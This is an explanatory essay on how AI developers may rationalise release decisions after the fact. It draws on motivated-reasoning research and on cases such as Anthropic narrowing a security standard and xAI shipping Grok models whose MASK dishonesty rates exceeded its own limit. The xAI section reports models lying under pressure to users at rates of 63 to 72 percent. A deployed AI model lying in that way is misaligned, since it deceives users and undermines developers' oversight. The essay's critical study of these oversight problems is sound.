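# Guarding AI safety decisions against after-the-fact rationalisation

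## What is after-the-fact rationalisation, and why is it hard to detect in AI safety decisions?

After-the-fact rationalisation means justifying a decision with reasons that did not produce it. Someone finds or reshapes these reasons after the decision is made, and may not realise they have done so. For example, a manager who hires a friend's daughter and later says the post badly needed her particular degree may sincerely believe it.

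The problem arises in AI safety because the companies that build the most capable models largely judge for themselves whether those models are safe enough to release. They write the rules, run the tests and interpret the results. Outsiders usually read the companies' reasons after the model is in use, and have to work out whether those reasons guided the decision or came later to defend it.

### From a safety framework to a release

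Many large developers publish a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, recounts that Anthropic tied levels of capability to required safeguards and committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. By December 2025 twelve companies had frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. A Californian law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply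 with it.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the usual order of risk management, in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then identifies and analyses the risks, and only then judges them against the "pre-established criteria". This order gives some protection against rationalisation, because people who have already committed to a limit cannot as easily switch to a more convenient one once they see the results. But the paper also stresses that there is no stable scientific consensus on the most advanced AI, so a developer may have good reason to revise criteria it set only a year before.

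OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the path in unusual detail, although Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework by August 2026. Before deployment, staff run automated tests on the model. They try to draw out its full ability (known as elicitation), for instance by testing a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score the company set beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold.

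One of OpenAI's thresholds for biology is whether a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Automated tests measure only proxies for this threshold, so someone has to judge whether the scores mean the model has crossed it. Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study. OpenAI describes the finding as partly a "holistic judgment". OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, gives an example. The company had thought that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, ran further evaluations, and concluded that it did.

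When a model crosses a threshold, a second report covers the safeguards and the remaining risk, and the committee recommends whether to deploy. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The same leadership appoints the committee's members and can act without waiting for them, though the board of directors can reverse the outcome.

Other developers divide the work differently. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. The board and a separate trust must also approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves the decision to an "appropriate governance function", and Google (2026)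 elsewhere says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. At all three companies, the decision ordinarily starts with people whose employer gains from a launch.

A release decision need not involve the public. A company can take serious risks by using a model on its own systems, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* covers an earlier stage, proposing that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue certain training runs.

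Outsiders learn about AI safety decisions mostly from system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a model and reports its tests, results and safeguards. A risk report assesses the overall risk from a developer's models and gives the developer's reasons for proceeding. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months rather than with each model. If it starts using a sufficiently risky model internally between reports, it has committed to explaining in the next one how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This explanation is useful, but the people writing it already know how things turned out.

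### Where judgment enters

Rationalisation needs room to work in, and the path from framework to release offers it in three places.

One such decision is setting or changing a threshold. In an invented example, a developer promises stronger safeguards for any model that completes 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks, then raises the figure to 75 percent. Actual frameworks leave room for this kind of change. Anthropic states that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic's policy requires board approval for changes to its text, but a developer can change what a threshold means in practice by choosing a different test.

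Another is the release decision, where someone must decide whether the evidence and the safeguards are good enough. For example, a company might get a borderline result on a biology test and launch its model anyway because it expects its filters to catch dangerous requests. These decisions have become harder as models improve. In a February entry in its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out one threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, and published an additional report on sabotage risk so as not to rely on that conclusion alone.

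Finally, rationalisation can occur in exception claims, which are claims that a rule that seems to apply to a model does not. For example, a hypothetical company that must test every new model might call its latest one an update and skip the tests. Insiders usually settle such cases. OpenAI gives its Safety Advisory Group the final say on whether its framework covers a model when this is unclear. Google allows a low-risk external deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, to go ahead without the usual capability assessment if its governance function accepts the risk. Both provisions are sensible, since running every test on every trivial change would waste effort that could be spent on dangerous models. But outsiders can easily miss exception claims, because a successful one may mean that no test took place and there are no results to publish.

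### Four histories behind one memo

Suppose the new model in the hacking example completes 68 percent of the tasks, which is over the limit of 60. Three weeks before launch, the developer raises the limit to 75, and its staff explain in a memo that many of the tasks are easier than a real intrusion. That memo could have come about in several quite different ways.

Perhaps the staff had concluded months earlier, before anyone tested this model, that the tasks were too easy, and the new limit follows from that work. In that case, the reason in the memo guided the decision.

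Alternatively, the result may have surprised them, so they rechecked the tasks, found the flaw and changed their minds. They would have kept the old limit if the tasks had been sound. This is honest revision on new evidence, and a developer that never did it would never correct its early mistakes.

In another version, the staff wanted the launch and looked for faults in the tasks only because the score blocked it. If the model had scored 50 percent, nobody would have looked. They found a fault and sincerely believe it settled the matter. This is unconscious rationalisation. It comes from motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence or choosing standards in a way that favours the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing.

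Finally, executives may have fixed the launch date first and told someone to write a justification that the writer does not believe, which is knowing fabrication.

The memo could be identical, word for word, in all four cases. Fabrication is probably the easiest to expose, because the people involved know what they are hiding, and a leaked message or a witness under oath may reveal it. Someone who has rationalised unconsciously believes the memo and would repeat it sincerely under questioning. The fault they found may also be real. Even if the tasks are too easy, the staff were biased in how they looked for faults, because they examined an unwelcome result closely and would have let a welcome one pass.

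In a company, the people who write the reasons for a decision are often not the people who make it. At Anthropic, subject experts draft the risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then rule on it. The drafters might describe their own thinking honestly while those two decide for other reasons.

### Why the text cannot settle it

After-the-fact rationalisation is hard to detect mainly because honest learning and bias would both lead people to relax a rule just before a release. Reading the stated reasons more carefully does not show which one was responsible.

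Evidence helps a reader choose between two explanations only to the extent that it is more likely under one than under the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader starts with even odds between honest revision and rationalisation, and that nine in ten honest revisers and eight in ten rationalisers would write a memo like the one above. After reading the memo, the odds are 9 to 8, which raises the probability of honest revision from 50 percent to about 53 percent. A better-written memo would not help much, since a capable team can write a good memo in both situations.

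The timing looks more suspicious than the text, but it is also weak evidence of rationalisation. OpenAI runs its tests before deployment, and Google assesses a new frontier model's critical capabilities before its first external deployment. New evidence about a model therefore tends to arrive in the weeks before launch, when delay is also most expensive, so honest changes of mind and rationalisations tend to come at the same time.

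Anthropic's log includes a small real example. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval its policy allowed. It said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, poorer work. This is plausible, because rushed elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is, so a longer interval could make the tests safer. But the company had also missed a deadline and then doubled the time allowed. Three days is trivial, and Anthropic deserves some credit for volunteering the lapse, but disclosing it doesn't rule out bias in how the company chose the remedy.

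Developers know about the danger. Anthropic commits to trying not to weaken the goals in its safety roadmap "simply because we are unable to achieve them". The intention seems right, but the commitment is nearly useless to an outsider trying to check it, because it depends on the company's motive and the company will give some other reason for any goal it weakens.

Google sets "alert thresholds", warning points meant to be triggered before a model reaches a dangerous level. If a model triggers one and the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the dangerous level still distant, its response may include updating the threshold. There is a strong case for allowing this, because a threshold set too low produces false alarms, which people learn to ignore. But the threshold exists partly to check the company's own impression that danger is far off, and this rule lets the company change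 the threshold on the basis of that impression. How much this matters depends on whether the company wrote down, before the threshold was triggered, what evidence would justify a change.

### Three questions to ask of any reasons

"Was this decision rationalised?" is too blunt a question to answer from documents. It helps to replace it with three narrower ones.

A trustworthy dated record can sometimes show whether the reasons existed before the decision. A missing record is weaker evidence, because people often act on reasons they never write down.

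No document can directly show whether the reasons given for a decision could have led to a different one, because the different decision was never made. The best evidence is probably a rule, fixed before the results are known, that sets which results lead to which action. OpenAI's indicative thresholds are only partly such a rule, because the company fixes the scores in advance but a high score leads to a committee's judgment rather than to a set action.

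Whether the reasons were good depends on whether the tests measured the danger and the safeguards worked. A developer can give its real reasons before making a decision, and those reasons can still be bad. For example, METR quotes a clear numerical criterion for deployment adopted by xAI, the developer of the Grok models, which requires a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK, a test of whether models lie. The criterion is public and anyone can apply it, but a model that answered dishonestly 49 percent of the time would pass.

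A "yes" to the question about dates does not imply a "yes" to either of the others, as some invented cases make clear.

| Case | Existed before? | Could have changed the decision? | Good reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company files a sound safety analysis a week before launch, but its executives would have launched whatever the analysis concluded | Yes | No | Yes |
| A company commits to hold back any model that fails a certain quiz, and would have done so, but the quiz has little to do with real attacks | Yes | Yes | No |
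| A company launches on instinct, and an engineer later shows that the model could not have done the harm in question | No | No | Yes |

Reasons that nobody had at the time could not have changed the decision, so a "no" on the dates also means a "no" on influence. But reasons that people did have at the time may not have influenced the decision either. In the first case in the table, a perfect timestamp would show only that the analysis was finished before the launch, and an outsider would still not know whether anyone had been prepared to act on it.

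## What does the evidence on motivated reasoning show?

Most research on motivated reasoning starts from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review by the social psychologist Ziva Kunda. Kunda argues that people who want an accurate answer use the ways of thinking they believe work best, while people who want a particular answer favour those most likely to lead to it. People in the second group reach the conclusion they want only if they can build "seemingly reasonable justifications" for it.

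Some experiments that Kunda reviews illustrate this limit. Researchers led some students to think that introversion helps people succeed academically, and others to think the opposite. The students were mostly extraverts. Those in the first group described themselves as less extraverted than the others did, but still as extraverts, presumably because they knew too much about themselves to go further.

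If this account is right, vague standards give bias more room than exact ones. Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg tested roughly this idea in *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation* (1989). Students rated themselves further above average on vague traits, such as sophistication, than on clearly defined ones, such as punctuality. When the researchers narrowed the definitions students could use, the self-ratings became less flattering.

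The 60 percent limit in the earlier hacking example is like "punctual", while OpenAI's biology threshold is more like "sophisticated", because it depends on whether help to a novice is meaningful. Kunda's account also implies that biased people will usually have a presentable argument, because without one they would have given up the conclusion.

### Hiring criteria that shift to suit the candidate

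The experiments closest to the problem of moving thresholds are about hiring. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen tested whether people redefine a job's requirements to suit the applicant they already prefer.

In the first of three experiments, 73 participants each read about one applicant for police chief, who was either a man or a woman and either "streetwise" or "educated". The streetwise applicant had 15 years in the town's police, five of them on the homicide squad, but only a two-year college degree. The educated applicant had a law degree and 20 years in police administration, but only three years on the street. Participants rated the applicant's strengths and how important each strength was for a police chief. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020) later reused the scenario and published it in full in *Creative destruction in science*.

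Asking for both ratings helps to separate two explanations of discrimination. Uhlmann and Cohen found that participants changed their view of the job, giving more weight to the credentials that the man happened to have, but did not do the same for the woman. They did not find that stereotypes distorted how participants saw the applicant, which would have led participants to rate a woman as less tough than a man with the same record.

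The bias appeared only when the researchers compared groups who had seen the same credentials attached to different names. Nobody could have detected it from a single participant's answers, because there is nothing odd about thinking that a police chief needs a good education, or that one needs experience on the street. Outsiders reading a developer's reasons for releasing a model have no such comparison group, because they see one model, one set of results and one decision.

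Participants who shifted the criteria in favour of men also tended to see themselves as more objective. In a 2007 follow-up, Uhlmann and Cohen made some participants feel objective by asking whether they agreed with statements such as "My decisions are rational and objective". These participants relied more on sexist beliefs when judging applicants. People's belief that they are being fair may therefore be poor evidence that they are.

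The second experiment, with 112 participants, used the job of women's studies professor. Participants favoured the woman and adjusted the criteria to suit her. This makes the finding more general, since people seem to adjust the criteria to suit whichever candidate they think belongs in the job.

The third experiment, with 117 participants, is the most relevant to AI developers. Some participants had to commit to the importance of each credential before they learned whether the applicant for police chief was a man or a woman, while others rated the credentials afterwards. Only those who rated them afterwards discriminated in favour of the man. This suggests that shifting criteria helped to cause the discrimination and did not merely accompany it.

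The result is neat but fragile, because the groups were small. With two sexes and two orders of events, 117 participants come to about 29 for each combination. Even if the man and the woman had received identical average ratings, the margin of error in the difference between them would have been about half a standard deviation either way, so we can't tell from this experiment whether discrimination disappeared or only shrank.

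### What happened when researchers tried again

Tierney and colleagues, including Uhlmann, combined the first 2005 experiment with one from 2007 and ran the combined experiment on a much larger scale. They published their analysis plan beforehand and recruited 3,251 people in the United States through an online survey firm.

The original pattern did not reappear. Male participants rated the female applicant slightly higher than the male one, by about 0.13 standard deviations, a difference just short of the usual cut-off for statistical significance. Female participants showed almost no preference, though they slightly favoured the man once the researchers excluded people who had failed checks. Overall, the applicant's sex had no effect on which credentials participants considered important. Of 194 scientists who forecast the results, 184 had expected male participants to favour the man.

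Participants who saw themselves as highly objective did adjust the criteria, but in favour of the woman, the reverse of the 2005 result. Perhaps feeling objective frees people to act on whatever preference they have, and preferences have changed. But this explanation would save the theory by reinterpreting a failed prediction, so we should not accept it too easily.

One new result did fit the idea of motivated discrimination. The researchers asked some participants to write about a time they had failed to live up to a value they cared about, expecting this threat to their self-image to make them more defensive. Men who wrote about a failure were less favourable to the female applicant than men who wrote about a success, but they still did not prefer the male applicant.

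Tierney and colleagues give possible reasons for the different results. The original experiments were more than 15 years old, and attitudes to women at work had changed since then. Participants who had taken part in similar studies before were also more likely to favour the woman, which suggests that some of them guessed the purpose and did not want to look sexist. The failed replication therefore does not prove that the 2005 findings were false at the time, but it does mean that they are not an established fact about how people choose.

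The replication did not test Uhlmann and Cohen's third experiment, because it had no condition in which participants committed to criteria first. But it weakens that experiment indirectly, because commitment was supposed to remove discrimination against women, and men in the larger replication showed no such discrimination. The third experiment is a small, promising result that still needs a direct repeat, so the case for fixing criteria in advance has to rest mainly on other work.

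### Committing to a standard before seeing the result

Better evidence comes from Ebersole's doctoral thesis, *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (2019). Its last study used a design that Lord, Ross and Lepper introduced in 1979. They asked people with strong views on the death penalty to judge research about it, and found that people on each side thought the studies that agreed with them were better done.

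Ebersole's version had 1,514 adult participants and concerned whether young children do better at home or in day care. Participants read about studies using two methods, one that assigned children to a type of care at random and one that compared children whom the researchers had matched statistically. Some participants had to say which method they considered more valid before they learned the results, while the rest learned the results before judging the methods.

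Tierney and colleagues reanalysed the data and confirmed the main finding. Participants who had not committed themselves rejected the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs, but those who had committed did not show this tendency. Ebersole also found that the committed participants revised their beliefs more in response to the evidence.

This sample is about thirteen times the size of Uhlmann and Cohen's, and the task is closer to a safety committee's job of judging whether a test is any good when its result may be unwelcome. *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) reports a related benefit in politics when people evaluate evidence blind. Scientists pre-register studies for the same reason.

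The reanalysis also contradicted an earlier experiment by Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011). That experiment studied people who believed home care was better for children but planned to use day care, and so had reason to hope that day care was just as good. They favoured whichever research method produced the answer they hoped for. Tierney and colleagues looked for the same effect in Ebersole's larger sample and found the opposite. Participants sided with what they already believed over what they hoped. Parents who had actually chosen between home and day care were no more biased than people who only expected to have children.

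Tierney and colleagues planned this reanalysis after Ebersole had collected the data, and it is difficult to measure what people secretly hope for. Still, committing in advance reduced the influence of expectations, but the reanalysis found no influence of wishes, so it could not show whether commitment would reduce that too. People at an AI company will often expect a new model to be safe because the previous one was, and also want it to be safe because they want to launch it. The best experiment supports using commitment to counter their expectations, but provides little evidence about whether it would counter their wishes.

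### Could the apparent bias be reasonable?

Critics of research on motivated reasoning argue that many of its findings show people reasoning sensibly. People with different prior beliefs ought to react differently to the same evidence, and doubting a surprising result is often correct. If a kitchen scale shows that a bag of flour weighs 40 kilograms, for example, it is reasonable to conclude that the scale is broken.

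A calculation with invented figures shows how far this argument holds. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous and an 80 percent chance that a test of it is sound. A sound test always gives the right answer, while a broken one reports danger or safety at random, with equal probability. The probabilities should then change as follows.

| | Before the test | If the result is "safe" | If the result is "dangerous" |
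|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the test is sound | 80% | 88% | 44% |
| Chance that the model is dangerous | 10% | 1% | 50% |

Even an evaluator with nothing to gain from a launch should therefore trust the test much less after a bad result than after a good one, so looking harder for faults in a test with an unwelcome result isn't by itself a sign of bias.

But the same evaluator should also become far more worried about the model. Someone who dismisses the test and remains 90 percent sure that the model is safe has made a mistake, because they used their confidence in the model to discredit the test and then ignored the remaining evidence. This suggests that outsiders should look at what a developer did after it explained away a bad result. If it ran a better test or added safeguards, it acted as if the result had worried it. A developer that went ahead without doing either needs a stronger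 explanation, such as a fault that would have produced the bad score whether or not the model was dangerous.

Large reviews have not ended the dispute. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2019) combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants and found that liberals and conservatives rated information more favourably when it suited their politics, to a similar degree. Baron and Jost replied in the same year that such experiments often cannot separate bias from a reasonable use of prior beliefs. *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (Coppock, 2016) reported 20 survey experiments on political persuasion, in which people with different views tended to move in the same direction when given the same information, as the rational account predicts. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (2025), Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller reviewed three questions that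 they considered still open.

The critics seem to be right about many of the classic experiments, including those on the death penalty. Their argument is weaker when researchers assign people an interest at random, because the two sides then start with the same beliefs on average.

### People with a stake in the answer

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of students negotiate a settlement in a lawsuit based on a real Texas case, in which an injured motorcyclist sued the driver of a car for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both read the same case materials and guessed what a judge would award, with a small payment for accuracy. If they failed to settle, the judge's actual award applied and both paid legal costs.

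The researchers varied when the students learned which side they were on. When students knew their side before reading the materials, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent when they learned it afterwards. Students who knew their side before reading also disagreed more about what the judge would award. They had no reason to start with different beliefs about the case, so the rational account has trouble explaining the gap. Having a stake in the answer while reading seems to have changed how they interpreted the evidence.

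Staff who interpret the results of a dangerous-capability test knowing that their team needs the launch are in the same position as the students who knew their side first. Someone who interprets the results before learning what their employer stands to gain may judge them more impartially, but this is hard to arrange inside a company whose income depends on the product.

Professional negotiators show a similar pattern. In *Choosing the Wrong Pond* (1996), Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein surveyed teachers' union leaders and school board presidents in Pennsylvania, who commonly argue about pay by pointing to comparable school districts. When asked which districts were comparable, the union leaders named districts with average salaries of about $27,600 a year, while the board presidents named districts with averages of about $26,900. Each list could look sensible by itself. This was a survey,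 not an experiment, so some negotiators may have chosen their lists tactically, but strikes were more common where the two lists differed more.

Auditors have a conflict of interest closer to that of an AI developer's safety staff, because the company whose accounts they check usually pays them. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company behind the accounts had hired them, and half imagined working for another company that did business with it. The first group was about 30 percent more likely to conclude that the accounts complied with the rules.

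No real money depended on these judgments, and the auditors knew that nobody would act on them. A real client may influence auditors more than an imagined one, but auditors in real engagements also risk lawsuits and damage to their reputations if they approve bad accounts. The experiment is good evidence that professional training does not remove the effect of taking a side, but it gives little idea of how large the effect is in practice.

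### Judging a decision after the outcome is known

Hindsight bias also affects anyone who explains a decision later, whether or not they have a stake in it. Once people know an outcome, they tend to believe it was more predictable than it was.

Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read about an early nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. People who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34 percent. Another group learned that the British had won, and had to give the probabilities they would have assigned without knowing this. They gave a British victory an average of about 57 percent. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies of the bias and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is modest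 but much better established than the shift in hiring criteria.

Ebersole found something similar when people judged themselves. Participants did a difficult word puzzle and reported the score they expected, either before the puzzle or afterwards. Those who reported it afterwards gave figures closer to their actual scores. They also changed their opinion of their own verbal ability less, presumably because they believed they had expected the result and so had little to learn from it.

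A developer that explains an internal deployment three months later faces the same problem. Its staff will tend to remember the risk as obviously small if nothing went wrong, and outsiders will tend to think the staff should have known if something did. A record made at the time of the decision protects against both mistakes. It can protect honest staff as much as it exposes careless ones, a benefit that companies may underrate.

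### When having to answer for a decision helps

Making people justify themselves to someone else, which psychologists call accountability, can reduce biased reasoning, but it can also make no difference or make the bias worse. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews when each outcome occurs.

"Accounting for the Effects of Accountability" (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) concludes that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and about how they reached the decision, and has views they don't know. People who can't tell what the audience wants to hear have to anticipate objections from several directions, while people who know its views tend to drift towards them. Those who have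 already committed themselves tend to spend their effort defending what they did.

An experiment that Tetlock published in 1983 shows that the timing of accountability matters. Participants read the evidence in a murder case in different orders. Those who did not have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to the evidence they read first. So did those who learned only after reading that they would have to justify it, since by then they had already interpreted the evidence. Participants who knew this before reading did not make the mistake.

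A published system card falls partly on each side of this line. It appears when the release decision is already public, so the staff writing it could easily slip into defending that decision. But they know from the start that they will have to publish one, and its readers include critics whose objections they can't fully predict. A safety team that reports to executives, by contrast, usually has a fair idea of what the executives hope to hear, which Lerner and Tetlock consider one of the worse conditions for independent thinking.

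Evidence from working managers supports this concern. In Brown's *Do the Right Thing* (1999), staff of several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and it could push them towards whatever was acceptable to the groups they answered to. Brown noted that this differed considerably from laboratory findings.

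It also matters whether people have to answer for how they decided or for how things turned out. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review chapter, describes experiments in which answering for the process had benefits, but also points out blind spots in that research. Judging AI developers on outcomes is also difficult because a reckless release may do no harm. If serious harms are rare, we could learn little about the quality of the decisions from years of good outcomes. Judging the process avoids this problem, though staff can learn to complete a procedure without thinking much about it.

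### From students to expert committees

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, who spent a few minutes on a problem that would not affect them. The people who decide whether to release an AI model know far more about the subject, discuss it for weeks and may face serious consequences. These differences could reduce bias, but relying on that would be unwise.

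Expertise offers only partial protection. Mahoney (1977) sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a scientific paper with identical methods but different results. The reviewers rated the methods more highly when the results agreed with their theoretical views. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) found hindsight bias among 167 federal magistrate judges. Judges who had learned the outcome of an appeal were more likely to think it had been predictable. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan notes that motivation can influence slow, deliberate analysis as well as quick reactions. Kunda's account suggests that expertise could even make motivated reasoning worse, because experts are better at finding credible faults in a test whose result they dislike.

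Knowing about a bias may not help much either. Rohner, Waldén and colleagues warned participants in a hiring experiment that people tend to favour attractive applicants, but the participants still favoured them. Training a developer's staff to recognise motivated reasoning may therefore not be enough to prevent it.

Few of these experiments involve people deciding together, as committees do. A colleague with different expectations can object to a convenient argument before anyone acts on it. But members who share an employer and a launch date may have the same blind spots, and will find it easier to settle on a justification together than any of them would alone. None of the experiments described here tested a committee of technical experts making a decision in which their own company stood to lose a great deal of money. The direction of the effects probably carries over to AI developers,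 because similar patterns appear among reviewers, judges, auditors and negotiators. The sizes of the effects do not carry over, and a half-hour laboratory task is not a sound basis for estimating how often a company would have decided differently if it had set its criteria first.

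## What happened when AI developers' own safety rules began to bind?

In 2025 and early 2026, four large AI developers released models even though one of their own safety rules seemed to block the release. Anthropic narrowed its rule about a week beforehand. xAI, OpenAI and Google kept their rules, and either set aside an unfavourable result or argued that the rule did not cover the case. At other times, developers announced that a model had reached, or might have reached, a threshold with burdensome consequences, and slowed their own work.

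### Anthropic narrows a security standard

In May 2025 Anthropic's policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was partly for models that could substantially help people make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It called for protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

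Anthropic's security standard had covered theft by employees. On 14 May the company changed the standard to exclude theft by any employee with access to "systems that process model weights". On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it had activated ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic described the change as minor and called the people it had left out "sophisticated insiders". It argued that stolen weights account for little of the danger from amateurs making weapons. ASL-3 also applied to models that could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and Anthropic argued that the risks from those models did not depend on theft either.

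Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected the day after the release. He doubted that the change was minor, because nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees had this kind of access. If the exclusion applied to everyone who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, it might cover a large share of the technical staff. Criminals commonly break into companies by hacking an employee's account, so a company that cannot stop its own staff from taking the weights may struggle to stop the outside criminals whom the standard still covered. The old standard had also let employees easily check the company's security by asking themselves whether they could steal the weights.

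Greenblatt was also concerned about whether Anthropic had complied with its policy, which required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could not rule out that a model needed it. If Anthropic had already reached that point with Opus 4 before 14 May, and its security met only the narrower standard, it had been breaking its own policy until it changed the text. Greenblatt did not claim this had happened, and suggested some innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep. A late security review might have found a gap, which the company temporarily addressed until it revised the policy. Or it might have reached its conclusion about the model only after 14 May, although that would have left barely a week before launch.

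Another commenter, not Anthropic, replied that even unbiased developers will sometimes relax a standard late, as they come to understand the risk better. But the commenter accepted that outsiders struggle to tell these developers from biased ones, and that this is a major reason to prefer something other than voluntary policies.

Greenblatt answered that developers publish policies in advance partly so that other people can object while there is still time. A late change removes that chance whatever the motive. This seems right, and it makes the motive less important than it first appears, because even an unbiased company can misjudge how many insiders it is leaving out. The commenter suggested that developers could allow public comment before a change takes effect. That would have caused Anthropic little difficulty if it had settled on the new standard a few months earlier.

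### The promise to define ASL-4

The release of Opus 4 also made an older commitment relevant again. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Keeping that promise would have prevented the company from defining the next level of danger while evaluating a model that might already have reached it.

On the day of the release, Obsolete published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, which accused the company of abandoning this promise. Anthropic had announced that it had "ruled out that Claude Opus 4 needs the ASL-4 Standard", but according to the article, the company's current policy did not publicly define that standard.

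An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated. A revision in October 2024 had redefined the levels as increasingly strict sets of safeguards, and no longer required the company to define future standards in advance. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete responded that the original promise had also included "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was getting close to a threshold, and that the current policy did not describe these in detail.

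The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic had disclosed the change. Anthropic did not explicitly mention the promise's removal in its main list of policy versions, but did discuss it in a marked-up comparison of the texts, linked from the same page. Obsolete updated its article to make this clear.

The evidence on timing favours Anthropic. If it dropped the promise in October 2024, it did so about seven months before releasing Opus 4, so that model's test results are unlikely to have been the reason. The company could already foresee that some model would reach ASL-3, and may have found the promise hard to keep, but that suspicion is weaker than the one about the security standard. Obsolete has the better argument on substance. When a threshold has no test, the company decides what evidence would show that a model has crossed it, and Anthropic was making that decision about a finished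 model that it wanted to release.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's limit on MASK, the lying test mentioned earlier, left much less room for interpretation. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, the company made "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" a condition of deployment. The test compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers when the prompt puts it under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and then explicitly contradicts it.

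Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9 percent for a new coding model. The card did not mention the limit, although critics have often described xAI as arguing that the limit did not apply to this model. xAI wrote that the model was intended for coding and that the company did not expect it to be widely used as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns".

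In the same card, xAI said it ran MASK on a coding model because customers could also use it as a general-purpose chat model. xAI therefore treated general use as likely enough to justify the test but too unlikely for the result to matter. These positions are compatible, but xAI did not explain how much general use would make the result a concern.

xAI had a proper way to make an exception. It wrote at the end of its framework that the expected benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified. It could have cited this passage, admitted that the model was over the limit and set out the benefits, so that readers could judge the argument. Instead, readers had to notice for themselves that a figure in one document exceeded a limit in another.

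*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay first posted on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the limit was "not conditional on capabilities or use case". Its author also complained that xAI had not revealed whether the model met the framework's other numerical limit, answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which drew on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the exception was backwards, because the limit belonged to xAI's rules on loss of control and a coding model that takes actions on a computer may pose more of that risk than a chatbot.

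xAI does not seem to have answered. When the essay appeared again a week later, its author added in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the company had not replied.

If xAI had excused the coding model because, as it said, few people would use it for general purposes, it should have treated a general-purpose model above the limit differently. Its next model, covered in September by the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), was general-purpose. Customers could run it with or without step-by-step reasoning, and without reasoning its dishonesty rate was 63 percent. xAI released it in both forms, did not mention the limit, and advised developers who particularly needed truthful answers to turn reasoning on.

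xAI also tested what happened when it added an instruction to answer truthfully. The rate fell to 21 percent with reasoning, but only to 54 percent without, which was still over the limit. The company gave inconsistent accounts of whether customers got this benefit. In one passage it wrote that it had implemented an honesty instruction in the model, and in another that the deployed instructions did not explicitly tell the model to avoid deception.

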